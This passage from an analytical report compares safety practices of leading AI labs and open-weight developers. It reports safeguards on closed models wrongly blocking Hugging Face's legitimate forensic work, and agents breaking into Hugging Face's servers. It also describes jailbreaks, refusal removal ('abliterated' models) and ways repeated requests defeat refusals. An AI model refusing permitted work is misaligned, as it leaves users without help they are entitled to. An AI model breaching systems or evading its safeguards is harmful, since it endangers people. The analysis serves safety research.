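Tests that cover several companies show how much the followers differ. Stanford University's HELM Safety includes five benchmarks on which a higher score means safer behaviour. One of them, HarmBench, consists of harmful requests. The scores below come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), and the average for the other four benchmarks is calculated from those scores.

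| Developer and model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Almost all of the variation between the models comes from HarmBench. The other four benchmarks were too easy to reveal differences, so the overall scores understate how much the models differ.

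On HarmBench, the leading labs average 0.85 and the followers 0.51, which suggests that followers' models are more permissive on average. But Google DeepMind scores level with Meta and far below OpenAI. xAI, an American company with a closed model, scores lowest, considerably below Meta's open-weight Llama 4. Neither a developer's country nor its decision to release weights explains this ranking. Stanford had not tested Z.ai's or Alibaba's models, and including them could change the followers' average considerably.

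Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result. A model can therefore do well on a test that allows one attempt per request and still fail against repeated attempts.

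The same rate of successful jailbreaks can be more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, even if both developers took equal care with refusal training. This is because, as UK AISI points out, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses some ways of responding to jailbreaks.

### Refusing legitimate work

A low compliance rate can also come from refusing people who have a good reason to ask. Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, had this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. Its staff needed to reverse-engineer what the attackers had used. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models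 instead, one of which was GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

GLM-5.2 helps with technical work on attacks without first establishing who is asking, which made it useful to Hugging Face but worried SaferAI and CAISI. Neither Claude's safeguards nor GLM-5.2 could distinguish a defender from an attacker. Claude's safeguards blocked a defender's request, whereas GLM-5.2 would have helped either one.

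Standard tests of excessive refusal would not have predicted the problem. XSTest, one of the HELM benchmarks, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and all six models in the table scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on it. Recognising that a question with an alarming word in it is harmless is much easier than recognising that someone handling real attack code is investigating a crime.

When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can block more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose ten of every 10,000 people who ask for help with exploits are attackers, and a filter blocks 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. It will block nine or ten attackers and about 500 legitimate users. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each attacker could do and whether the legitimate users can get help elsewhere. Blocking 500 researchers might be justified if the model could help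 cause a pandemic, but in routine software security work it could leave many systems less well defended.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals can change their tactics within a week and organisations such as hospitals can't adapt that fast. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Google, a leading lab, signed the letter and Anthropic did not, so the dispute is not simply between leaders and followers.

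The defenders' argument is strongest for hacking, where people can counter threats faster than in biology. Hugging Face's experience is therefore a reasonable argument for GLM-5.2 working with exploits, but not for it answering sensitive biology questions.

Developers can also reduce unnecessary refusals. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused to help with AI safety research substantially less often than earlier models. A company that wants to help defenders but not everyone can check who its users are, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 before it released the weights. These checks are better evidence of care than a high refusal rate, which a company could achieve by blocking every request that mentions an exploit.

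## What releasing the weights does to safeguards

Once Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it could no longer check who was using the model, because anyone with suitable hardware could run it without dealing with Z.ai. Several other safeguards also stop working when any company releases a model's weights.

### Which layers survive

Developers of closed models combine several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. The table shows what happens to each layer when anyone can download the model.

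| Layer | What it does for a closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps the model from learning some dangerous material | Survives, though an attacker can try to teach the model the missing material |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline harmful requests | Comes with the download, but users can remove it cheaply |
| Input and output filters | Block harmful requests and answers | Work only where the person or company running the model keeps them on |
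| Monitoring | Lets the developer look for signs of misuse | Doesn't reach private copies |
| Account bans | Cut off abusive customers | Fail, because a banned customer can run a copy |
| Restricted access | Limits risky abilities to vetted users | Ends when the weights come out |
| Later patches | Fix a weakness for every user at once | Reach only users who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Takes a dangerous model out of use | Closes the developer's own service and leaves every copy working |

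Data filtering and refusal training shape the weights, so their effects are in every copy. The other six layers depend on the developer controlling access to the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, makes a similar distinction and adds that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

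A case at Anthropic shows several of the lost safeguards working together. According to CBS News, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

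However, few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Most users of such a model will rely on a hosting company, which can filter requests and ban customers. This protects against people who use the most convenient service, but a determined attacker can look for a host with no filters or rent the hardware to run the model.

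Licences offer little extra protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the two main conditions in Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro are that hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement with Moonshot and that very large products must display the model's name. Moonshot could use those agreements to require filters, but only from hosts above that revenue threshold.

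### Copies with the refusals removed

Removing a model's refusals takes little expertise or money, and only one person has to do it. Everyone else can download the result.

CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models modified to remove their refusals. Özcan and colleagues had already found thousands of such models in 2025, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He sells protection against this kind of problem, but the counts suggest he is close to right about popular models.

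The counts show that modified copies are easy to find, but not how many people download them or why. Some users will have legitimate reasons, such as studying malicious code that an ordinary model refuses to discuss. The 8,000 entries returned by a search for the label probably include several sizes and file formats of the same model, which would make the number of separate models lower.

Harmful use is better documented for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Making a weapon takes far more than making an image, so this evidence is a poor guide to how many people would succeed at making one. It does show that people who want to do harm will seek out modified models.

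Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own documents may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change. An open-weight developer cannot check what its users have done to the model.

### The form of release and the developer's effort

Much of the difference between an open-weight follower and a closed leading lab comes from releasing the weights. Anthropic would lose the same six layers if it published Claude's weights, and OpenAI lost them for gpt-oss. Their absence is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek or Z.ai takes less care in building its models.

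The developer's effort before release determines what the model learns, how well the unmodified model refuses harmful requests, whether anyone tests a modified version, and whether outsiders see the results. A common jailbreak, for example, worked far more often on DeepSeek's unmodified R1-0528 than on American models. For closed models such as xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Muse Spark, all eight layers of safeguards are available, so the form of release can't explain weak safeguards in those models.

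The benefit of refusal training depends on who is seeking harmful help. Suppose 100 people want such help from an open-weight model. Eighty use the official version, and 20 find a modified copy that never refuses. If the official version refuses half the time, 60 of the 100 get help. Raising its refusal rate to 95% cuts that number to 24, but further refusal training can't bring it below 20. If those 20 are the most skilled and persistent, most of the catastrophic risk may come from them.

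Developers choose how to release their models, though. Publishing a model that can't help much with a weapon, even after modification, gives up little safety. If a modified version could help much, the developer gives up six layers of safeguards that it could have kept, and good refusal training doesn't make up for them.

### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

Data filtering is the most promising safeguard for open weights because an attacker can't recover knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The team came mainly from UK AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

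They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). One model saw all the data. For the others, the researchers removed text on biological subjects relevant to weapons, in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It passed more than 90% of the documents without further checks.
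2. A small language model that the researchers had trained to recognise dangerous biology read the documents that the program had flagged, and decided which to remove.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. They estimate that filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

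The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological threats. The original set was a poor test because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

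The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text on the same subjects, in up to 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of those defences also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, whereas the filtered models regained none of the missing knowledge. Filtering therefore also protects against a well-meaning company accidentally weakening the safeguard through fine-tuning.

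The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Standard benchmarks could still miss some effects of removing so much text, much of it harmless.

The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they borrowed for the experiment had cost more than $200,000 to make. That expense might stop a lone novice, but a state programme could easily pay it.

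A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage can read it without a model. That point is less reassuring when a model can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. Adding a second defence, which disrupts how the models process dangerous biology, prevented them from using the passage. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

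These were also small models with weak general abilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. Casper and colleagues note that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need more extensive filtering. Larger models might also infer missing facts from related material that the filter lets through. Filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, which suggests that the method's success depends on how a developer carries it out.

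By the time of the study, several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had also mentioned filtering their data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result, so outsiders had little to copy from leading labs on this safeguard.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Filtering has worked poorly on general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour.

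A developer can remove much of a model's detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens and still sell a model that writes good software. The model would be less useful to vaccine researchers, but most customers would not notice.

Hacking is closer to a general skill. A model that can find flaws in a program to repair them has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Deleting articles about attacks from the training data leaves the programming manuals and bug reports that teach the model how software fails, and deleting those too would ruin a coding product. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

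Missing hacking skills are probably also easier to restore than missing biology skills. A computer can check immediately whether an attack on a practice system worked, so an attacker can have a model practise thousands of times without an expert marking the results. OpenAI used automatically checked hacking challenges when it tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous. In biology, the equivalent check may take weeks in a laboratory.

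### Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training to limit its hacking ability while keeping its general coding skills. According to The Indian Express, the company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

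How Moonshot built the model may explain why. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber material from mid-training, a stage that follows the main training, and from reinforcement learning. The *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the filtered material, but K3.1 Pro started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. Removing the material could limit what further training added to that knowledge, but better general coding would still make the model better at hacking.

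Moonshot also published scores for other companies' models, which IT之家 reproduced. All are percentages, and higher scores mean greater hacking ability.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash-1017 | – | – | 85.7 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
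| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

If these figures are right, Moonshot met its aim as worded. K3.1 Pro is behind the closed models on both tests that include them. On Moonshot's own test, it is also behind DeepSeek's model, which it would have overtaken without the measures.

But the "absolute frontier" is a lenient standard. The leading labs set it with closed models, which they can monitor and restrict, so an open-weight developer could always stay just behind them and still release very dangerous weights. Attackers' abilities depend more on what they can already download. K3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so its release may well have given attackers new capabilities.

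The measures doubled the model's failure rate on xdev-bench-hard, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker often needs only one flaw that works. If real flaws were as easy to exploit as those in the test, and success on each were independent, an attacker with three to try would succeed at least once about 99.3% of the time with K3.1 Pro and 99.9% with the unrestricted version. The reduction in ability could matter more against real systems, which are usually better defended than test systems. The scores don't show how much of that ability an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

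No outsider had verified the results when The Indian Express reported them. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Neither institute appears to have published a similar test of K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, keeping to the date it had set at launch, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they are on Hugging Face. Moonshot had also committed to a release date when it launched K3. Five days after the K3.1 Pro release, FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but that its refusals failed under attack.

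Moonshot nevertheless gave up some performance in a field where AI companies compete, and it published a comparison showing how small the reduction was. This would be unexpected if followers were careless. Outside pressure may have contributed, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the launch. Moonshot must have made most of its training decisions before then, though it could have anticipated the rules.

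### What else a careful developer can do

Casper and colleagues argue that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data. A developer can still make this harder, and can find out how dangerous the modified model would be before deciding whether to release the weights.

Filtering the data before the main training is probably the most useful step, at least for biology. The developer can then add training that makes the remaining safeguards harder to remove, have skilled testers attack the finished model as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and release it in stages.

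A developer can also publish its filters with the model. Attackers will switch them off, but many businesses that host models want such filters and would otherwise have to build their own. After release, the developer can track modified versions and how people use them. It can't recall copies, but what it learns can inform its decision about the next model.

If the tests go badly, the developer can keep the weights private or release a less capable model. Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Only verified users would get the weights of the most dangerous models, and only for approved purposes. Nobody has found a way to stop these users from leaking the weights, so the scheme would work best with few recipients and strong security.

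### The case for open weights

More than 70 companies defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. They acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to respond by prohibiting the models, arguing that they make advanced AI more accessible and let people find and repair vulnerabilities.

Outside scrutiny is a strong argument for releasing weights. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings, repeat each other's experiments and test modifications that a company might not permit on its own service. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. UK AISI uses open weights in some of its research. *Deep Ignorance* released its models so that others could study how filtering changes them.

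Finding a problem in an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded, however. Mindgard spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce information about bombs, chemical weapons and terrorist plots. It told Moonshot and received no reply, according to CBS News. Even if Moonshot had released a fix quickly, it would have reached only the users who installed it. Outsiders may find fewer flaws in a closed model, but the developer can fix the ones they find for all users. Researchers could also get much of the benefit of open weights through supervised access to a closed model's weights, if leading labs were willing to grant it.

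Open weights help defenders who can't get suitable access to a closed model. Moonshot argues that with open weights, more organisations could inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face's use of open models after the July break-in supports this argument.

The main reply is that early publication shortens the head start that leading labs can give defenders. UK AISI found that this head start was already shrinking. Leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models on hacking by six to ten months through most of 2025, and by four to seven months in its July 2026 tests. Publishing the weights sooner would help defenders whom the leading labs had left out, but attackers would get them at the same time. Defence is much slower in biology, so the better question there is whether anyone should publish such a model at all.

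Open weights also put pressure on the leading labs' prices and make customers less dependent on those labs. A business can keep its data on its own machines and use the same model for years, even if the developer discontinues it. UK AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers would benefit from the lower costs, but so would the far larger number of people doing ordinary work.

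Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Supporters of open models can fairly cite this record, but it is weaker evidence about newer models, since earlier ones may have been harmless only because they weren't capable enough. Özcan and colleagues add that a single serious misuse could turn the public against open models, so supporters also have reason to want careful testing.

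The companies' letter opposes a ban, which leaves room for agreement on tests before release and on holding back particular models.

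## Followers and leaders compared at equal capability

Followers could fairly object to any comparison of models released in the same month, because a weaker model can do less harm and its developer has less to test for and guard against. In April 2026, DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Anthropic and OpenAI models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, but DeepSeek had no need to protect the public from abilities that V4 Pro didn't have. The leading labs apply the same reasoning in their own frameworks, which require more protection only once a model crosses a threshold.

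A fairer method compares each follower with a leading lab at the time when the lab's model could do about as much:

1. Choose a follower's model.
2. Find the leading lab's model that scored about the same in an evaluation that neither company ran.
3. Look up what the leading lab tested for that model and which safeguards it applied.
4. Compare this with what the follower had done by the time of its own release.

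If followers' safety practices are still weaker than leaders' when the two are compared at equal capability, followers take less care, or at least document less of it. Otherwise, they are only behind in capability.

Step 2 requires a common scale. CAISI takes one from the statistics of school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

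CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek presented R1 in January 2025 as performing on a par with o1, which OpenAI had released in full less than seven weeks earlier. Independent scores suggest that the January model was weaker than o1 and that a lag of nearly six months is more plausible. Epoch AI gives R1's May update 142.2 points on its index, almost exactly o1's score. In CAISI's tests, the update solved 44.6% of a set of software problems, compared with 25.4% for the January version, and 35.5% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 16.7%.

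OpenAI published a system card with o1. Under the framework it used then, it rated o1 as medium risk for biological and chemical weapons and for persuasion, and as low risk for hacking and autonomous action. Apollo Research and METR also tested the model. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release any model it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

DeepSeek released R1's weights without any results on dangerous capabilities and published its safety report eight months later. OpenAI had not found that a model of R1's strength needed the heavier protections it later gave GPT-5, so the lack of such protections in R1 doesn't show that DeepSeek was careless. But DeepSeek gave no evidence that R1 was as safe to release as o1, and OpenAI's ratings covered o1 only as a closed model.

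### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. This comparison is less favorable to DeepSeek, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. OpenAI had no proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon, but its framework still required safeguards before release. One classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a second model checked the flagged answers for dangerous content. OpenAI could also ban users.

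DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights, so such a filter cannot cover downloaded copies. DeepSeek may have run private tests, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found little or nothing to assess in evidence up to June 2026.

CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 on general capability across five domains. None of them covers weapons work, and the closest is natural science, where V4 Pro correctly answered 90% of a set of graduate-level questions. GPT-5 had scored 87% in CAISI's tests the year before. Written questions are a poor test of how much a model can help in the laboratory, but DeepSeek had no reason to assume from these scores that V4 Pro was safer than GPT-5 in biology.

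DeepSeek's own benchmark results weaken the objection. They put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's estimate is more convincing, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and V4 Pro did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones. But a developer has to choose its precautions before it sees CAISI's results. If DeepSeek believed its own figures, it should have taken the precautions appropriate to a model two months behind the leaders.

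### GLM-5.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6

CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology and chemistry but not in hacking. On 5 February, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking, again as a precaution.

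The overall match therefore suggests that GLM-5.2 needed safeguards for biology, and the hacking match suggests that it may have needed them for hacking too. AISI's results support the hacking match. When AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level from novice to expert.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. Its safety framework set no formal threshold for hacking. Its system card reports that Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of the company's hacking tests, so those tests could no longer measure much further progress. Copying Anthropic in February would therefore have given Z.ai a better process for managing biological risks than hacking risks.

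According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. It did report that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 in August, but the model was also more dangerous. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3's ability to build working exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

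Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai also began with vetted partners, but released the weights after two weeks. Both companies evidently thought a model with this ability needed restricted access. But they kept the restriction for different lengths of time, and only Anthropic could tighten it later.

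The evidence for this match comes from a competitor and covers one kind of hacking. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 longer attack scenarios built by Irregular, an AI security company. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

### Comparing like with like on release

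All four comparisons are between an open-weight model and a closed one, so some of the differences could be due to how the models were released. Epoch AI's index includes two pairs without this problem.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 points and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 141.4. Both companies released the weights, less than two months apart. OpenAI tested its model by deliberately training it to be dangerous and published the results, while Z.ai documented no tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons or hacking. This is good evidence that neither lower capability nor open weights explains the gap in documented testing.

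Among closed models, xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 points and OpenAI's o3, which was almost three months older, scored 147.3. OpenAI published o3's system card at launch. xAI published Grok 4's card six weeks after launch, but it included tests on biology, chemistry and hacking. The difference between these two companies is much smaller than the one between OpenAI and Z.ai.

These scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's range for GLM-4.6 runs from about 133 to 147, so two models with nearly equal scores might not be equally capable.

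### How much the matches vary

The same follower can look two months behind or eight, depending on who measures the lag and how.

| Model | Measurement | Closest leading models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
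| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST's estimate in The Straits Times, hacking | Leading US models | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, hacking index | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |

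AISI places less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. A model might also stall in a long attack because it loses track of its plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Real models are more uneven than CAISI's scale implies, because the scale is built on the assumption that a model with more ability has a better chance on every task. V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both scored above 95% on all three tests, but it solved about 32% of the hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. Some of the apparent equality in mathematics could come from tests that have become too easy to separate the models.

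An average can hide the ability that matters most, as it does with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% on the benchmark of Chrome flaws, while unnamed leading American models averaged 76.2%. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the gap reflects a difference in ability.

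The benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as making the program crash. K3 scored more than two-fifths as high as the leading models but never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI / CAISI. If the flaws were equally hard and the attempts independent, K3's zero successes in 41 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/41)).

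But K3 completed all 32 steps of the institutes' attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that in earlier tests. A developer that relied on K3's average score, or on either test alone, could misjudge which safeguards it needed.

To choose safeguards, a developer should therefore identify which leading lab's model equals its own in each dangerous domain. If estimates disagree, it should use the more capable match, because it can relax a precaution later but can't recall released weights. Under this rule, Z.ai would have used the February models as its match for hacking. Governments have published no comparable estimates of the lag in biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The most direct evidence on biology is SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind closed models.

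### What a later release changes

A follower could reply that the same capability is less dangerous when it arrives later. By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Developers had also seen how people used models of similar strength. For this reason, AISI treats the lag as preparation time.

For attackers with little hardware, open models lag closed ones by more than the headline figures. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, which is based on the length of tasks the models can complete and applies to models running on hosted services. On a separate capability index, the best open model that fits on one server was ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

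The defenders' advantage depends on how fast they act. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful attack at $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In July, AISI had found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in hacking. If that lag remained the same, open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. A nine-month lag would move that to June.

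Those dates depend on a steady lag. AISI's test was also easier than a real attack because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Many could patch their systems by spring, but those running old software might not be able to.

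A leading lab's experience with its own model is also less reassuring about open-weight models than it looks. If nobody used GPT-5 to help make a weapon, OpenAI's filters and account bans may be part of the reason. Months without an incident would then show that GPT-5 was safe with those protections, but not what would happen with V4 Pro's weights, which people can run without them.

A follower that publishes weights also has less room for error. Suppose both companies miss a dangerous ability in testing and discover it a month after release. The leading lab can then block it, limiting exposure to one month. Copies of the follower's model might remain useful to attackers for three years, 36 times as long. The harm per month would probably fall as defences improved, but it would have to fall a long way to offset the longer exposure. Later release is therefore a better argument for lighter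 safeguards on a closed model than for less testing of an open one.

### Whether the most capable model is the riskiest

SaferAI argues that the most capable model isn't necessarily the riskiest, because safeguards and access also affect how much harm people can do with a model. In SaferAI's tests, the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 refused far more hacking tasks than GLM-5.2 did.

A less capable model can pose a greater risk than a leading one if its safeguards are weak enough. Let c be the chance that a model can carry out an attack and b the chance that its safeguards stop the attacker. The attacker then succeeds with probability c × (1 − b). For example, this probability is 0.025 for a leading model with c = 0.5 and b = 0.95. For an open-weight model with c = 0.12 and no effective safeguards, it is 0.12, almost five times as high.

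But the result depends on the attacker. If a skilled attacker gets past the closed model's safeguards half the time, the closed model gives 0.25 and is again more dangerous. The open model may therefore be more useful to casual attackers but less useful to the most skilled. A weaker model also has to be capable of the attack. Kimi K3 never managed to take full control of Chrome, so its lack of safeguards mattered little there. It mattered more for attacks on a weakly defended company network, which the model could sometimes carry out from start to finish.

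## Weakened promises and accidents at the leading labs

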